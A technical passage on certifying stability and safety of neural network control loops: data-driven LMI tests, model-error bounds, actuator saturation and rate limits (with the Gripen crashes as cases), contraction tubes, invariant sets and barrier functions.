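An engineer can also skip the estimate of γ_Δ and test the loop against every plant that agrees with the data. *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Coulson and Xu, 2026) does this for a known neural network that controls an unknown linear plant, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), whose states are all measured. Without noise, sufficiently varied data determine A and B completely, and the method is equivalent to the linear matrix inequality (LMI) test of Yin and colleagues for a known plant. With noise, many pairs of A and B could have produced the data. A single, larger LMI then proves local stability for all the corresponding loops and gives a set of starting states from which each one settles.

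The method was tested in simulation on a pendulum with two states, controlled by a network with two layers of 32 neurons. The data covered three steps of 0.02 seconds. The certified set of starting states had an area of 1.76 without noise and 1.42 with noise. The noise was very small, since the assumed bound on its total energy limits the change in an angle to at most 0.0007 radians per step. The simulation also used a linearized pendulum, so the certificate does not cover the nonlinear pull of gravity at large angles. A motor lag would add a state that the method does not account for.

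The data must also vary enough to separate the effect of the state from the effect of the command, and data from normal operation may not vary enough. Suppose a plant x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) always runs with u = −0.5x. The recordings then show only the combination a − 0.5b. If the state halves at each step, the plant could have a = 1 and b = 1, or a = 3 and b = 5. A new controller with u = −0.9x would reduce the state to a tenth per step on the first plant and multiply it by −1.5 per step on the second. Zhang and his co-authors suggest collecting suitable data through planned open-loop experiments, and leave weaker data conditions to future work.

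If the engineer already has an interval for every entry of A and B, *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) provides a certificate for all plants within those intervals. The certificate only requires checking the combinations in which every entry is at one end of its interval. With two states and one input there are at most 64 of these, but with six states and two inputs there can be 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion. The paper therefore also derives simpler LMIs that avoid checking every combination. The theorem assumes the intervals are given. The pulse test with reading errors of up to 0.01, for example, would place a between 0.45 and 0.55 and b between 0.29 and 0.31, if the plant really has one state.

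Basu, Dey and Jagtap (2025), in *Neural Controller for Incremental Stability of Unknown Continuous-time Systems*, drop the assumption of linearity and rely on slope limits. They train a controller together with a function that measures the distance between two trajectories and has to decrease over time. Training checks the conditions at sampled states and inputs, and demands that they hold with some room to spare. If every condition, written as a quantity that must not be positive, is at most η at the samples, no point is farther than ε from a sample, and the quantity has a Lipschitz bound of L, then it holds everywhere if

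η + L · ε ≤ 0

With L = 10 and ε = 0.01, the conditions must hold at the samples with a margin of 0.1. The proof covers the whole region, including the states between the samples. The case studies include a single-joint robot arm, a jet engine and a spacecraft.

The method requires known Lipschitz constants of the plant and a simulator or other black box that can start from any chosen state. If the black box is a simulator, the certificate applies only to the simulator, and the difference between the simulator and the machine must still be bounded. The number of samples needed to cover the state space also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, a plant with six variables needs a trillion samples, and the conditions have to hold for pairs of samples.

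### When the network is the model

Networks with built-in stability often serve as models of the plant, but the model can be stable when the plant is not. Suppose the plant multiplies its state by 1.05 at every step, and a designer fits a model that is built to allow no factor above 0.95. Training will give 0.95, the closest value allowed. If the state starts at 1, the model predicts 0.08 after 50 steps, while the plant reaches 11.5.

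Contraction does limit how prediction errors accumulate. Let the model be contracting with rate α and no overshoot, and let the plant's next state always be within δ of the model's prediction from the same state and command. If the model and the plant receive the same commands, the distance E between their states satisfies

E(t+1) ≤ α · E(t) + δ

The old distance shrinks by the factor α and the new error adds at most δ. If both start in the same state, the distance therefore never exceeds

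δ + αδ + α²δ + … = δ/(1 − α)

With α = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit on the error is 0.2, however long the prediction runs. If α were 1.05, the error could reach 2.1 after 50 steps and would keep growing.

The unstable plant does not contradict the formula, because its one-step error is 0.1 times the state and has no fixed bound. If something keeps the state between −1 and 1, δ is 0.1 and the formula gives a limit of 2, which is correct but useless because two states in that range can't be more than 2 apart.

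The same formula applies to the closed loop of controller and model if that loop is contracting. The controller then reacts to the actual state, and α is the rate of the whole loop instead of the model alone. Suppose α is 0.95, an engineer has established that δ is at most 0.01 within some region, and the modeled loop stays at least 0.2 inside the region's edge. If the real loop starts from the same state, it stays in the region. While it is inside and at most 0.2 from the modeled loop, the next step leaves it at most 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.2 away, so it is still inside.

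Schoellig and colleagues describe how to obtain δ for a linear model with known limits on its coefficient errors, by treating the model error as part of the disturbance. Suppose the coefficient of the state is off by at most 0.02 and the coefficient of the command by at most 0.05, while the state stays below 5 and the command below 2 in magnitude. Then the error per step is at most 0.02 × 5 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.2, plus any outside disturbance. This calculation requires limits on the states and commands, but the limits on the states are often what the engineer is trying to prove. The step-by-step argument above is one way to avoid this circularity.

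### Accuracy against a strict bound

A built-in Lipschitz bound on the model helps with finding δ. Suppose the prediction error is 0.01 at the samples, every state in the region is within 0.02 of a sample, and the plant has a Lipschitz bound of 1.2. If the model's bound is 0.95, the error between samples can be at most

0.01 + (1.2 + 0.95) × 0.02 = 0.053

If the model's bound were 10, the result would be 0.234. The plant's bound of 1.2 is still an assumption, but the network's construction removes the uncertainty about the model's bound.

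However, a network whose bound is too strict can't represent the plant. If a function rises with slope s for inputs from −1 to 1, and the network has a smaller Lipschitz bound L, its error is at least s − L at one end of that range. This is one reason the REN with the strictest bound was the least accurate on the F-16 data.

For long-term predictions, both effects enter δ/(1 − α). Suppose the plant multiplies its state by 0.98 per step, the state stays between −1 and 1, and training leaves an error of 0.01 beyond what the built-in rate makes unavoidable.

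| Built-in rate α | One-step error δ | Limit on accumulated error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 10 |

The best choice is the plant's own rate. A faster rate forces the model to be wrong at each step, while a slower one lets small errors persist longer. A designer who doesn't know the plant's rate has to try several and compare the limits. The test error alone would not distinguish the last three rows.

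### When a new policy changes the data

Training a new policy can change the model error even if the plant stays the same, because the new policy can produce different states and commands. A network's built-in property still holds under this distribution shift, but δ and γ_Δ come from data recorded under the old policy and may be wrong for the new one. If δ rises from 0.01 to 0.05 in newly visited states, the limit with α = 0.95 rises from 0.2 to 1.0, and the earlier margin of 0.2 would no longer be enough to keep the real loop inside the tested region.

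The gain of a linear model error does not depend on the policy, but that of a nonlinear one can. Suppose the error system is

e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) + 0.3u(t) + 0.1u(t)³

For commands between −0.5 and 0.5, its gain is (0.3 + 0.1 × 0.25)/0.5 = 0.65, so γ_Q must stay below 1.54. If a new policy sends commands of up to 2, the gain rises to 1.4 and γ_Q must stay below 0.71. A network built to a gain bound of 1.5 still satisfies that bound, but the stability theorem no longer applies.

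Fitting the old data perfectly doesn't prevent this. Li (2026), in *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, constructs an example in which the controller updates its model at every step. Whenever the output y is at least 0.25 in magnitude, the real plant's next output equals the last command. The model, however, includes an adjustable narrow region in which the plant subtracts 2y from the command, and each update places this region at the current output. The controller's target output is zero, so it sends 2y to cancel the subtraction in the model. The real output then doubles, whereas a command of zero would have brought it to zero in one step. Starting from 1, the output goes to 2, 4, 8 and so on. The previous outputs all lie outside the new region, so the updated model fits every past measurement exactly, but its next prediction is wrong again.

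Li's example depends on parameter estimates that can drift without bound. He proves that the loop is stable and that the average tracking error approaches the level caused by noise if the estimates stay in a fixed bounded set containing the true value and the plant meets further conditions. The result covers common deep neural network models and allows for unmodeled dynamics if they are small enough. The size of these dynamics limits how accurately the output can follow its target, so even an adaptive controller with a stability proof needs a bound on the dynamics its model class omits.

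The plant can also change while the policy stays the same. Cao, Shen and Quan (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, show a learned drone controller that diverges when the drone has 1.5 times its original mass. They give a condition under which a Lyapunov certificate survives such a change. If the Lyapunov function originally falls at a rate of at least η|x|², and the change in the plant adds at most c|x|² to its rate of change, stability remains proven as long as c is below η. A one-state plant shows the condition:

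rate of change of x = x + u, with u = −1.5x

The state decays at a rate of 0.5. If the plant's coefficient changes from 1 to 1.4, the loop is still stable, but at 1.6 it diverges. Cao and his co-authors obtain the decrease of the Lyapunov function from a network trained on samples, and they treat that network's output as exact in their proof. A formal certificate would therefore also need a bound on the network's error.

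### Training on many simulated plants

Domain randomization is a practical way to prepare a controller for plants that differ from the nominal model. The designer draws masses, friction coefficients and other parameters at random, simulates the controller on each resulting plant and trains it to perform well on all of them. This can greatly improve robustness, but it doesn't provide a bound on the model error.

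*End-to-end QP-based policies* (Vega, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a simulated lunar lander that has to take off again. About half the lander's mass at touchdown is propellant, which sloshes in the tank and disturbs the vehicle's motion. The controller can't measure the slosh, so its internal model describes the lander as a rigid body. The controller chooses thrust and engine angle by model predictive control (MPC), and training adjusts only the weights it places on different errors and commands.

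They trained two versions of this controller in simulations that modeled the sloshing propellant as a pendulum. The pendulum's mass, length and damping were fixed for one version and varied at random for the other. They then tested both on the same 1,000 simulated vehicles, which had different slosh properties and starting conditions. The worst landing error of the version trained with randomization was less than a third of the other's. Both versions have the same structure and internal model, so the improvement came from the training distribution and added no computation during flight.

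If the 1,000 simulated vehicles are independent draws from the same distribution, the probability that one more draw would land farther from the target than the worst of them is at most 1 in 1,001. But the simulated vehicles all move in a vertical plane and have a single slosh pendulum. The bound therefore does not apply to a real lander that also moves out of that plane or whose propellant sloshes in several ways at once.

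Even within the chosen range of parameters, the worst sampled plant may not be the worst one possible. Take the plant x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + bu(t), with b between 0.7 and 1.3, and the controller u(t) = −1.2x(t). Each step multiplies the state by 0.5 − 1.2b. This factor is −0.46, −0.7 and −0.94 at b = 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, so a designer who simulated only these three plants would find all three loops stable. At b = 1.3 the factor is −1.06, and the loop diverges.

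Training can put more weight on the worst samples. Vega and colleagues use an adjustable average that moves from the mean cost toward the highest cost as a parameter β increases. For two plants with costs of 1 and 3, the mean is 2, and the adjustable average is 2.43 for β = 1 and 2.93 for β = 10. For a simple linear plant, they also compare a controller trained on the worst sampled case with a conventional robust design. The conventional design minimizes a certified upper limit on how strongly any plant in the family can amplify disturbances. The trained controller minimizes the largest amplification among the sampled plants and frequencies, which avoids the conservatism of the certified limit but provides no proven limit for plants between the samples.

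## Actuator limits

The proofs so far assume that the plant receives exactly what the controller commands. But motors have a maximum torque, and valves can only open so far. If the controller commands more than the actuator can deliver, the actuator delivers only its maximum, which engineers call saturation. A stable plant can usually tolerate saturation, but on an unstable plant it makes global stability impossible.

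### States that no controller can recover

Suppose the actuator of the unstable plant

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

can only deliver commands between −1 and 1. From a state of 4, the strongest command takes the plant to 4.8 − 1 = 3.8, then to 3.56, and the state can reach zero after nine steps. From 5, the state stays at 5, because 6 − 1 = 5. From 5.1, it grows to 5.12, 5.144 and so on. No controller can bring the plant back from a state of size 5 or more, whatever its architecture or training.

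A constant push of 0.5 halves the limit on the side it pushes toward, because the actuator has to use half its strength to cancel the push. The lowest possible next state is then 1.2x − 0.5, which is smaller than x only if x is below 2.5.

The earlier certificate for this plant covered every controller whose slope stays between 0.3 and 2.1, and guaranteed that any two runs get at least 10 percent closer at each step. This guarantee fails when the actuator is limited. With u = −1.2x, the initial commands for runs that start at 3 and 4 both exceed the actuator's limit, so the actuator applies −1 in each run, and the distance between them grows from 1 to 1.2 in one step. Both runs can still reach zero, but a run that starts at 5.1 never does.

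*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture to control engineers on the basic limits of feedback, explains why bounded commands cannot stabilize an unstable linear plant from every starting state. In the direction in which the plant diverges, the growth is proportional to the state, while the actuator's effect has a fixed maximum, so the growth is always larger far enough from the target. Stein adds that the argument also holds for limits on how fast the actuator can move.

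### Stable plants and base controllers

Clipping two commands never increases the difference between them, so saturation has a Lipschitz bound of 1. If a network has a Lipschitz bound of 0.4, that bound still holds after the actuator clips its output. For the stable plant x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t), the small-gain theorem guarantees stability with any controller whose gain is below 0.5, so the guarantee for this network still holds when the actuator saturates.

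The actuator's limit still reduces performance. A constant disturbance of 3 takes this plant to 6 without control, and an actuator with a limit of 1 can reduce that only to 4.

Plants whose state neither grows nor decays on its own, such as x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), lie between stable and unstable plants. A controller with commands limited to ±1 can bring this plant back to zero from any state, but from 100 it needs at least 100 steps. *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026), a review of stability guarantees with time limits, notes that bounding the commands does not rule out global stability in finite time if that time may depend on the starting state.

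For the Youla construction, Barbara and colleagues assume that the base controller makes the loop contracting from every state. This cannot be true when the plant is unstable and the actuator is limited. Even with Q = 0, the controller fails if a disturbance takes the state to 5.1.

The network can also cause the failure, because it shares the actuator with the base controller. Suppose the base controller is −1.2x, the state is 4, and Q adds 5 for a single step. The total request is −4.8 + 5 = 0.2, which takes the state to 5. An unlimited actuator would bring the state back to zero in the next step, but the limited one can no longer bring it back.

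A regional guarantee can still hold under actuator limits, covering starting states within a stated region and disturbances below a stated size. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback* (2026) points out that earlier global results for nonlinear plants require a stable plant, or a base controller or observer that already works globally. The paper describes the controllers that stabilize a plant locally, around a linear base controller. To use a local guarantee on a machine, an engineer also needs to know how large the region is.

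### Requested and applied commands

A Youla controller contains a model of the plant, and it matters whether this model receives the requested command or the clipped one. For the same stable plant as before, the loop is stable without an actuator limit when Q multiplies the innovation by −1. Suppose the limit is 1 and a gust pushes the output to 3.

| Steps after the gust | Innovation if the model receives the clipped command | Innovation if it receives the requested command |
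|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 5.375 |

In the last column, the model responds to a command of −3 while the plant receives only −1. The difference enters the innovation like a new disturbance, and Q outputs an even larger command. The plant is stable, so its output is bounded, but the actuator stays at −1 and the output stays at −2 long after the gust has ended. Saturation here is a model error with a gain of 2, so the small-gain condition limits γ_Q to 0.5. If the model instead receives the clipped command, saturation is part of Q, and any stable Q is safe as long as the model is otherwise exact.

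The software also has to use the actuator's actual limit. If it clips commands at 1 but a weak battery reduces the motor's limit to 0.9, the difference acts as a disturbance of up to 0.1. *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* recommends that a certificate state the magnitude and rate limits, how long saturation may last, and whether the guarantee applies to the computed or the applied command.

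Controllers with memory can have a related problem called windup. Suppose a controller adds 0.1 times the tracking error to its request at every step, and the target is 3. With a limit of 1, this plant can only reach 2, so an error of 1 remains and the request keeps growing. After 100 steps at the limit, the request is 10 above the limit. If the target then drops to 1, the request falls by only 0.1 per step, so the actuator stays at its maximum for another 100 steps.

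The effect of saturation on a contracting network eventually fades, because the influence of the network's past state decays at the rate α. But with α = 0.999, half of that influence can remain after almost 700 steps.

Anti-windup methods adjust the controller's memory when the actuator saturates, for example by pausing the sum. Kapasouris, Athans and Stein (1988), in *Design of Feedback Control Systems for Stable Plants with Saturating Actuators*, add a supervisory loop that leaves the original linear controller unchanged for small references and disturbances. Anti-windup is less effective on unstable plants. Glattfelder and Schaufelberger, in *Antiwindup and Override Control for Exponentially Unstable Systems with Actuator Constraints*, found that the standard technique could not enlarge the very limited region from which such a loop recovers. They propose a design based on override control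 that does enlarge it, though no design can exceed the limit of 5 in the example.

### Rate limits

All physical actuators also have a maximum speed, set by the power supply, hydraulic pressure and similar factors, according to the patent *Method and apparatus for phase compensation in a vehicle control system*. To follow a sinusoidal command with an amplitude of A degrees and a frequency of f cycles per second, an actuator must reach a peak speed of 2πfA degrees per second. For 10 degrees at 2 cycles per second, this is 126 degrees per second.

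The table shows what an otherwise ideal actuator with a limit of 60 degrees per second does at this frequency.

| Commanded amplitude | Speed required | Delivered amplitude | Phase lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4° | 50°/s | 4° | 0° |
| 10° | 126°/s | 7.5° | 41° |
| 15° | 188°/s | 7.5° | 60° |
| 20° | 251°/s | 7.5° | 68° |

In the lower three rows, the actuator always moves at full speed and traces a triangular wave. It reverses only when it meets the returning command, which happens later for larger commands, so the lag grows with amplitude. Tests with small commands don't reveal this effect. In a feedback loop, more lag can make an oscillation grow, which adds more lag.

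A small-gain certificate may no longer hold once a rate limit is added, even if the plant is stable. Suppose two actuators can each move by 1 per step. One receives a command of 0 and the other a command of 1, and then both receive 100. They stay 1 apart for another 99 steps, although their commands are now equal. Larger commands would make the gap last longer, so a rate limiter has no finite incremental gain. Its ordinary gain can also exceed 1, as when commands of 1, 2, 3, 0 and 0 produce positions of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1.

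A built-in Lipschitz bound can limit how fast the command changes. If a memoryless network has L = 5 and its measurement changes by at most 10 units per second, its command changes by at most 50 per second, which this actuator can follow. The limit on the measurement's rate of change has to include noise. At 100 readings per second, noise of up to 0.1 in either direction can add 20 units per second to the measurement's rate of change, and so up to 100 per second to the command's.

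### Aircraft that reached their rate limits

Many fighter aircraft are unstable by design, because instability can make them more efficient and agile, and they depend on fast control surfaces. Stein describes a simulation of the X-29, an experimental aircraft whose deviations double roughly every 0.12 seconds at some speeds. Small step commands gave ordinary responses, with an overshoot of about 100 percent. With larger commands, the surfaces reached their rate limit, and a very small further increase in the command made the aircraft diverge. *A Brief Study of Conditionally Enabled Phase Compensated Rate Limiters* (2008) describes the onset of oscillations associated with rate limiting as "cliff-like".

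The Swedish JAS 39 Gripen crashed while landing in February 1989, during one of its first test flights. Stein cites press reports that the control hardware had worked, and that the control laws became unstable when the control surfaces reached their rate limits. The official findings were not yet available when he wrote. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but in August 1993 another Gripen, flown by the same pilot, crashed during a display over Stockholm.

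Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the official Swedish investigation, describes the second accident. The pilot briefly moved the stick fully to the right to level the wings as he left a slow turn. The aircraft rolled about 20 degrees too far, and as he corrected this, its nose rose unexpectedly. After two oscillations in roll and pitch, the nose pitched up steeply at low speed and the pilot ejected. He was unhurt, but about 15 people reported injuries, most of them fairly minor. The report attributes both crashes to deficiencies in the control system.

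Research on flight control also implicates rate saturation in the 1992 crash of a YF-22, an American fighter prototype. Both the YF-22 and the Gripen experienced pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections sustain the motion because the aircraft responds too late. Neither aircraft used a neural network, but a network steering an unstable aircraft would use the same actuators.

*Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) reports that the aircraft's control system typically provides a phase margin of 45 degrees, which a saturated rate limiter drastically reduces. The 41-degree lag in the table would use up almost all of that margin. Phase-compensated limiters reduce the delay when a command reverses. They recovered a large percentage of the lost phase in simulations reported in *Phase Compensated Rate Limiters for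 Alleviation of Pilot-Induced Oscillations* (2005).

These limiters do not make the actuator faster. Stein suggests treating a rate limit as a loss of bandwidth for large signals, since amplitude times frequency cannot exceed the limit. At an amplitude of 10 degrees, a limit of 60 degrees per second leaves a bandwidth of about 6 radians per second. He recommends a bandwidth at least ten times the aircraft's rate of divergence, and the X-29 diverges at a rate of about 6 per second. Redesigning the controller to use less bandwidth can reduce the danger, but the controller then performs worse, especially on unstable plants.

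### Building the limit into the network

A designer can guarantee that a network's commands stay within the actuator's limits by passing its output through a squashing function. *Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform* (2026) uses tanh, a smooth curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The network's commands never exceeded 0.95, while a conventional controller was at the actuator limits for 14.5 percent of the run. The paper concludes that its stability analysis of the network controller holds throughout the run, whereas saturation invalidates the conventional controller's nominal analysis.

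Squashing the controller's output into the actuator's range makes the requested and applied commands equal, provided the actuator is fast enough, but it doesn't make more states recoverable. In the unstable example, the controller u = −tanh(1.2x) also fails when x starts at 5 or above.

Designers can also enforce actuator limits with hard clipping, but it matters whether they include the clipping in training. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) clips the network's output to satisfy the limits but trains the unclipped version, so good training results don't show how well the applied controller performs.

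Another approach is to penalize large commands during training. In the economic-cost example of Barbara and colleagues, the cost at each step was

|u| + 500 · max(|u| − u_max, 0)

so exceeding the soft limit u_max by 0.1 added 50. The trained controller stayed within the limit most of the time, with small, short excursions. If u_max were a hard limit, the actuator would not deliver those excursions, and the stability proof assumes that it does. One of the plant's equations, without disturbances, is

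rate of change of x₃ = −x₂ + u

and the base controller, with perfect measurements, sends u = x₂ − 1.5x₃ to cancel x₂. A limited actuator can't do this when x₂ is large, so a penalty on u would not preserve the global guarantee even if training removed every excursion from the simulations.

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) builds hard saturation into the controller instead of using penalties. It argues that penalties shift training away from the stability conditions, and that verifying the limits afterwards adds substantial computation. *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) instead handles limits on states and commands during training, for plants that are already stable. Its architecture guarantees stability even if training does not converge, but it does not guarantee that the limits hold.

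### Certified regions for the limited loop

A regional guarantee has to leave enough of the actuator's range for the base controller. In the unstable example, let the base controller be u = −kx and clip the network's contribution to between −b and b. The largest region in which the total request stays within the limit, and which the loop never leaves, is

|x| ≤ 5(1 − 2b)

with k chosen so that the actuator just reaches its limit at the edge.

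| Limit b on the network | Base gain k | Largest certified state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.225 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

In the second row, for example, the worst next state from 2.5 is 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.25 = 2.5. The network's range counts twice because the base controller must both leave room for the network's command and be able to counteract it. An outside disturbance of up to d reduces the region further, to 5(1 − 2b − d).

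Ravasio, Saccani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems*, apply this idea to plants modeled by recurrent networks. They use LMIs to find a base controller and an ellipsoid of states that the loop, once inside, never leaves under any disturbance within a known bound and any network command within a chosen box. A REN then supplies the extra command. The controller clips this command to the box and sends the clipped value to the internal model as well. If the loop starts inside the ellipsoid, it remains stable and within the limits on commands and outputs for every parameter setting of the REN. The stability guarantee can be global if the plant allows it; otherwise it is regional. As in the scalar example, a larger box generally improves performance but can shrink the region until it is too small to use.

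Ravasio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated process that neutralizes acid, where the controller adjusts the flow of an alkaline liquid. The flow stayed within its limits. Over 20 runs, deviations toward acidity fell by an average of 7.9 percent compared with a version trained on ordinary tracking error. The certificate sets no hard limit on how fast the flow may change, although the training objective discouraged large changes. It also assumes that the controller has access to all ten states of the recurrent model, which may not correspond to anything a sensor can measure. For this case, they propose estimating the states with an observer, but the certificate must then account for the estimation error.

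## From stability to staying within safety limits

Most machines have limits on their states as well as on their commands. A robot has to stop before it hits a wall, and a reactor has to keep its concentrations within a permitted range. Stability concerns where the state ends up, so a stable machine can still break its limits on the way there or settle in the wrong place.

### How a stable loop becomes unsafe

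Suppose x₁ is a cart's distance from its target, x₂ is a second state of the loop, both are in metres, and

x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t) + x₂(t)
x₂(t+1) = 0.9x₂(t)

Both states decay to zero from any starting point. But if the cart starts at x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 0.3, x₁ first rises to 0.3, 0.54 and then 0.73 m. It passes 1 m at the sixth step and peaks at 1.16 m, so the cart would hit a wall at 1 m. The overshoot β in the definition of contraction allows for this transient growth. With α = 0.95, the smallest valid β for this loop is about 7.6. The contraction bound therefore allows x₁ to reach 2.3 m, twice the actual peak, and the rate α alone gives no limit on x₁.

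Disturbances can also push a stable loop out of its safe set. The loop x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t) is stable, but under a constant disturbance of 0.1 the state settles 1.0 from its target, because 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.0. If the safety limit is 0.8 from the target, the state ends up outside the safe set.

A stable system may converge to an unsafe target. For example, x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1r with target r = 5 converges to 5 on every run, even if x is a position on a platform that ends at 4. Contraction makes the runs converge to one another, but not necessarily to a safe path. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021), a tutorial, bounds the distance from a target trajectory and leaves the choice of that trajectory to a separate planner.

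Some states within the limits lead to a later violation, as Schoellig and colleagues point out, so being within the limits now is not enough either. In the cart example, starting at x₁ = 0 is safe only if x₂ is at most 0.258, and starting at x₁ = 0.9 is safe only if x₂ is at most 0.14. The states from which the loop never breaks its limits form an invariant set, because every later state on a run that starts in this set is also in it. To prove safety, an engineer has to find an invariant set inside the safe set and start the machine there.

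### From a contraction rate to a tube

Contraction can provide such a proof if the disturbance has a known bound. Suppose disturbances and model error together move the state by at most δ per step, and the loop contracts at the rate α. Without overshoot, the gap between the real run and the planned one stays within δ/(1 − α), the same limit as for accumulated prediction errors. An overshoot β can enlarge the effect of each push by that factor, so in general

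largest deviation = βδ / (1 − α)

The states within this distance of the planned path form a tube, and a real run that starts on the plan never leaves it. For example, take a cart with

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

where w is at most 0.1 in magnitude. The controller sends the planned command minus 0.1 times the deviation from the plan. There is a wall at 2 m, and the actuator's limit is 1 in either direction.

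| Step | Result for the cart | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Find the loop's rate and overshoot | α = 0.9, β = 1 | a proof for plant model and controller together, throughout the region of use |
| Bound the disturbance | δ = 0.1 | limits on outside forces and on model error |
| Compute the tube | radius 1.0 m | a start on the plan, or a known initial gap |
| Tighten the position limit | plan stays below 1.0 m | the true position of the wall |
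| Tighten the command limit | planned commands within ±0.9 | the feedback gain, which reserves 0.1 × 1.0 |
| End the plan in an invariant set | planned cart rests below 1.0 m | a controller that can hold the machine there |

Raising the feedback gain from 0.1 to 0.5 makes α 0.5 and shrinks the tube to 0.2 m. The plan may then reach 1.8 m, and the feedback still needs only 0.1 of the actuator's range.

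A tube needs a bound on the largest deviation in terms of the largest disturbance. The gain bounds used so far limit the output's size relative to the disturbance's, where size is the square root of the sum of squares over all time steps. Under a steady disturbance, this size keeps growing. A disturbance of 0.1 has a size of 10 after 10,000 steps, so a gain bound of 10 allows an output of size 100, which could in principle be a single reading of 100. *Tube-Certified Trajectory Tracking for Nonlinear Systems With Robust Control Contraction Metrics* (2021) computes separate largest-deviation bounds for states and commands and subtracts the resulting tubes from the limits. The designer can also minimize the tube for position alone, which helps near obstacles.

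If the tube is too wide, there may be no safe plan. In an example from *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* (2023), an aircraft has to fly past obstacles. The planner found no route with an earlier learned controller's tube, but it found one with the new controller's narrower tube. Training only penalizes violations of the contraction conditions, though, so the conditions may still fail at some states.

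If β is above 1, the tube's cross-section is not an invariant set, because a deviation can grow before it shrinks. Designers usually avoid this by measuring distance with a weighted sum of squares that decreases at every step. For plants modeled by recurrent networks, *Decentralised model predictive control of recurrent neural network models* (2026) uses this approach to derive an ellipsoid that the deviation cannot leave under any permitted disturbance.

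### Tubes for nonlinear machines

A fixed tube has to be wide enough for the worst conditions. Bongard, Krieger and Lohmann (2026), in *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis*, let the tube of a simulated racing car grow and shrink as it drives. Its size σ follows

rate of change of σ = −cσ + f

where c is the contraction rate minus a correction, and f depends on how strongly the uncertainty acts in the car's present state. With c = 2 per second, for example, σ settles at 0.05 if f is 0.1 and at 0.2 if f is 0.4. The uncertainty consists of tyre forces that are off by up to 2.5 percent and outside forces of up to 150 newtons. The tube widened most where the same controller without tightened limits would have broken them.

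The racing result does not prove safety. The formal contraction calculation used polynomial approximations of the car's equations and required a low contraction rate. Bongard and colleagues therefore also checked contraction on simulated trajectories, but this does not prove contraction at the states between them. They also made the limits on lateral position and combined acceleration soft, so the optimizer may exceed them, with a penalty, if it cannot otherwise find a solution.

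Engineers can also calibrate a tube from recorded runs. *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) guarantees, with a chosen probability, that states and commands stay within their limits. Tightening the limits changes the trajectories and could invalidate the calibration, so the method splits the data and reserves one part for setting the tightened limits. For random disturbances, *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) derives a tube whose radius depends on the loop's contraction and remains tight when the permitted failure probability is very small.

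### Invariant sets without a Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz bound can be a wasteful way to find an invariant set. Take the stable plant with a network φ and a disturbance of at most 0.1:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + φ(x(t)) + w(t), with φ(x) = 0.1 · tanh(4x)

The network has a Lipschitz bound of 0.4. Using only this bound, an engineer can show that |x| after each step is at most 0.9|x| + 0.1, so the smallest range they can prove the loop stays within is |x| ≤ 1.0. But this network's output never exceeds 0.1, so the loop also stays within |x| ≤ 0.4 if it starts there, because 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4.

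Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, automate this argument for linear plants with bounded model error. Their algorithm

1. assumes a range for the measurements
2. uses a network verification tool to bound the commands over that range
3. calculates which measurements those commands, the disturbance and the model error could cause.

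If the result fits inside the assumed range, the loop never leaves that range. Otherwise, the algorithm enlarges the range and tries again until the result fits or the range exceeds a safety limit.

This direct method provably succeeds whenever the corresponding Lipschitz test does. On a linearized cart-pole, the Lipschitz test could certify errors in the measured pole angle of at most 0.014 degrees. The direct method certified errors up to 5.3 times larger, which is still only about 0.07 degrees. It also works for networks whose commands jump between discrete levels, which have no Lipschitz bound. Stability doesn't imply safety, and the converse also fails, since the state may wander inside the invariant set forever. The direct method therefore doesn't prove that the target is stable.

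*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati, Aouf and colleagues, 2023) instead bounds how far the output of the network's loop can differ from that of a reference loop with a trusted controller. Both loops start in the same state, and the bound also applies before they settle. It limits the largest gap to a fraction of the two output signals' combined size, which is the square root of the sum of their squared sizes. If the fraction is 0.05 and the sizes are 3 and 4, the combined size is 5 and the outputs are never more than 0.25 apart. If the reference loop stays at least 0.25 inside its limits, the network's loop therefore stays within them too.

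### Barrier functions

Engineers can also write the safe set into the controller. A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside, and the controller may only reduce it gradually. In a simple discrete-time version, every command has to satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − a) · h(present state)

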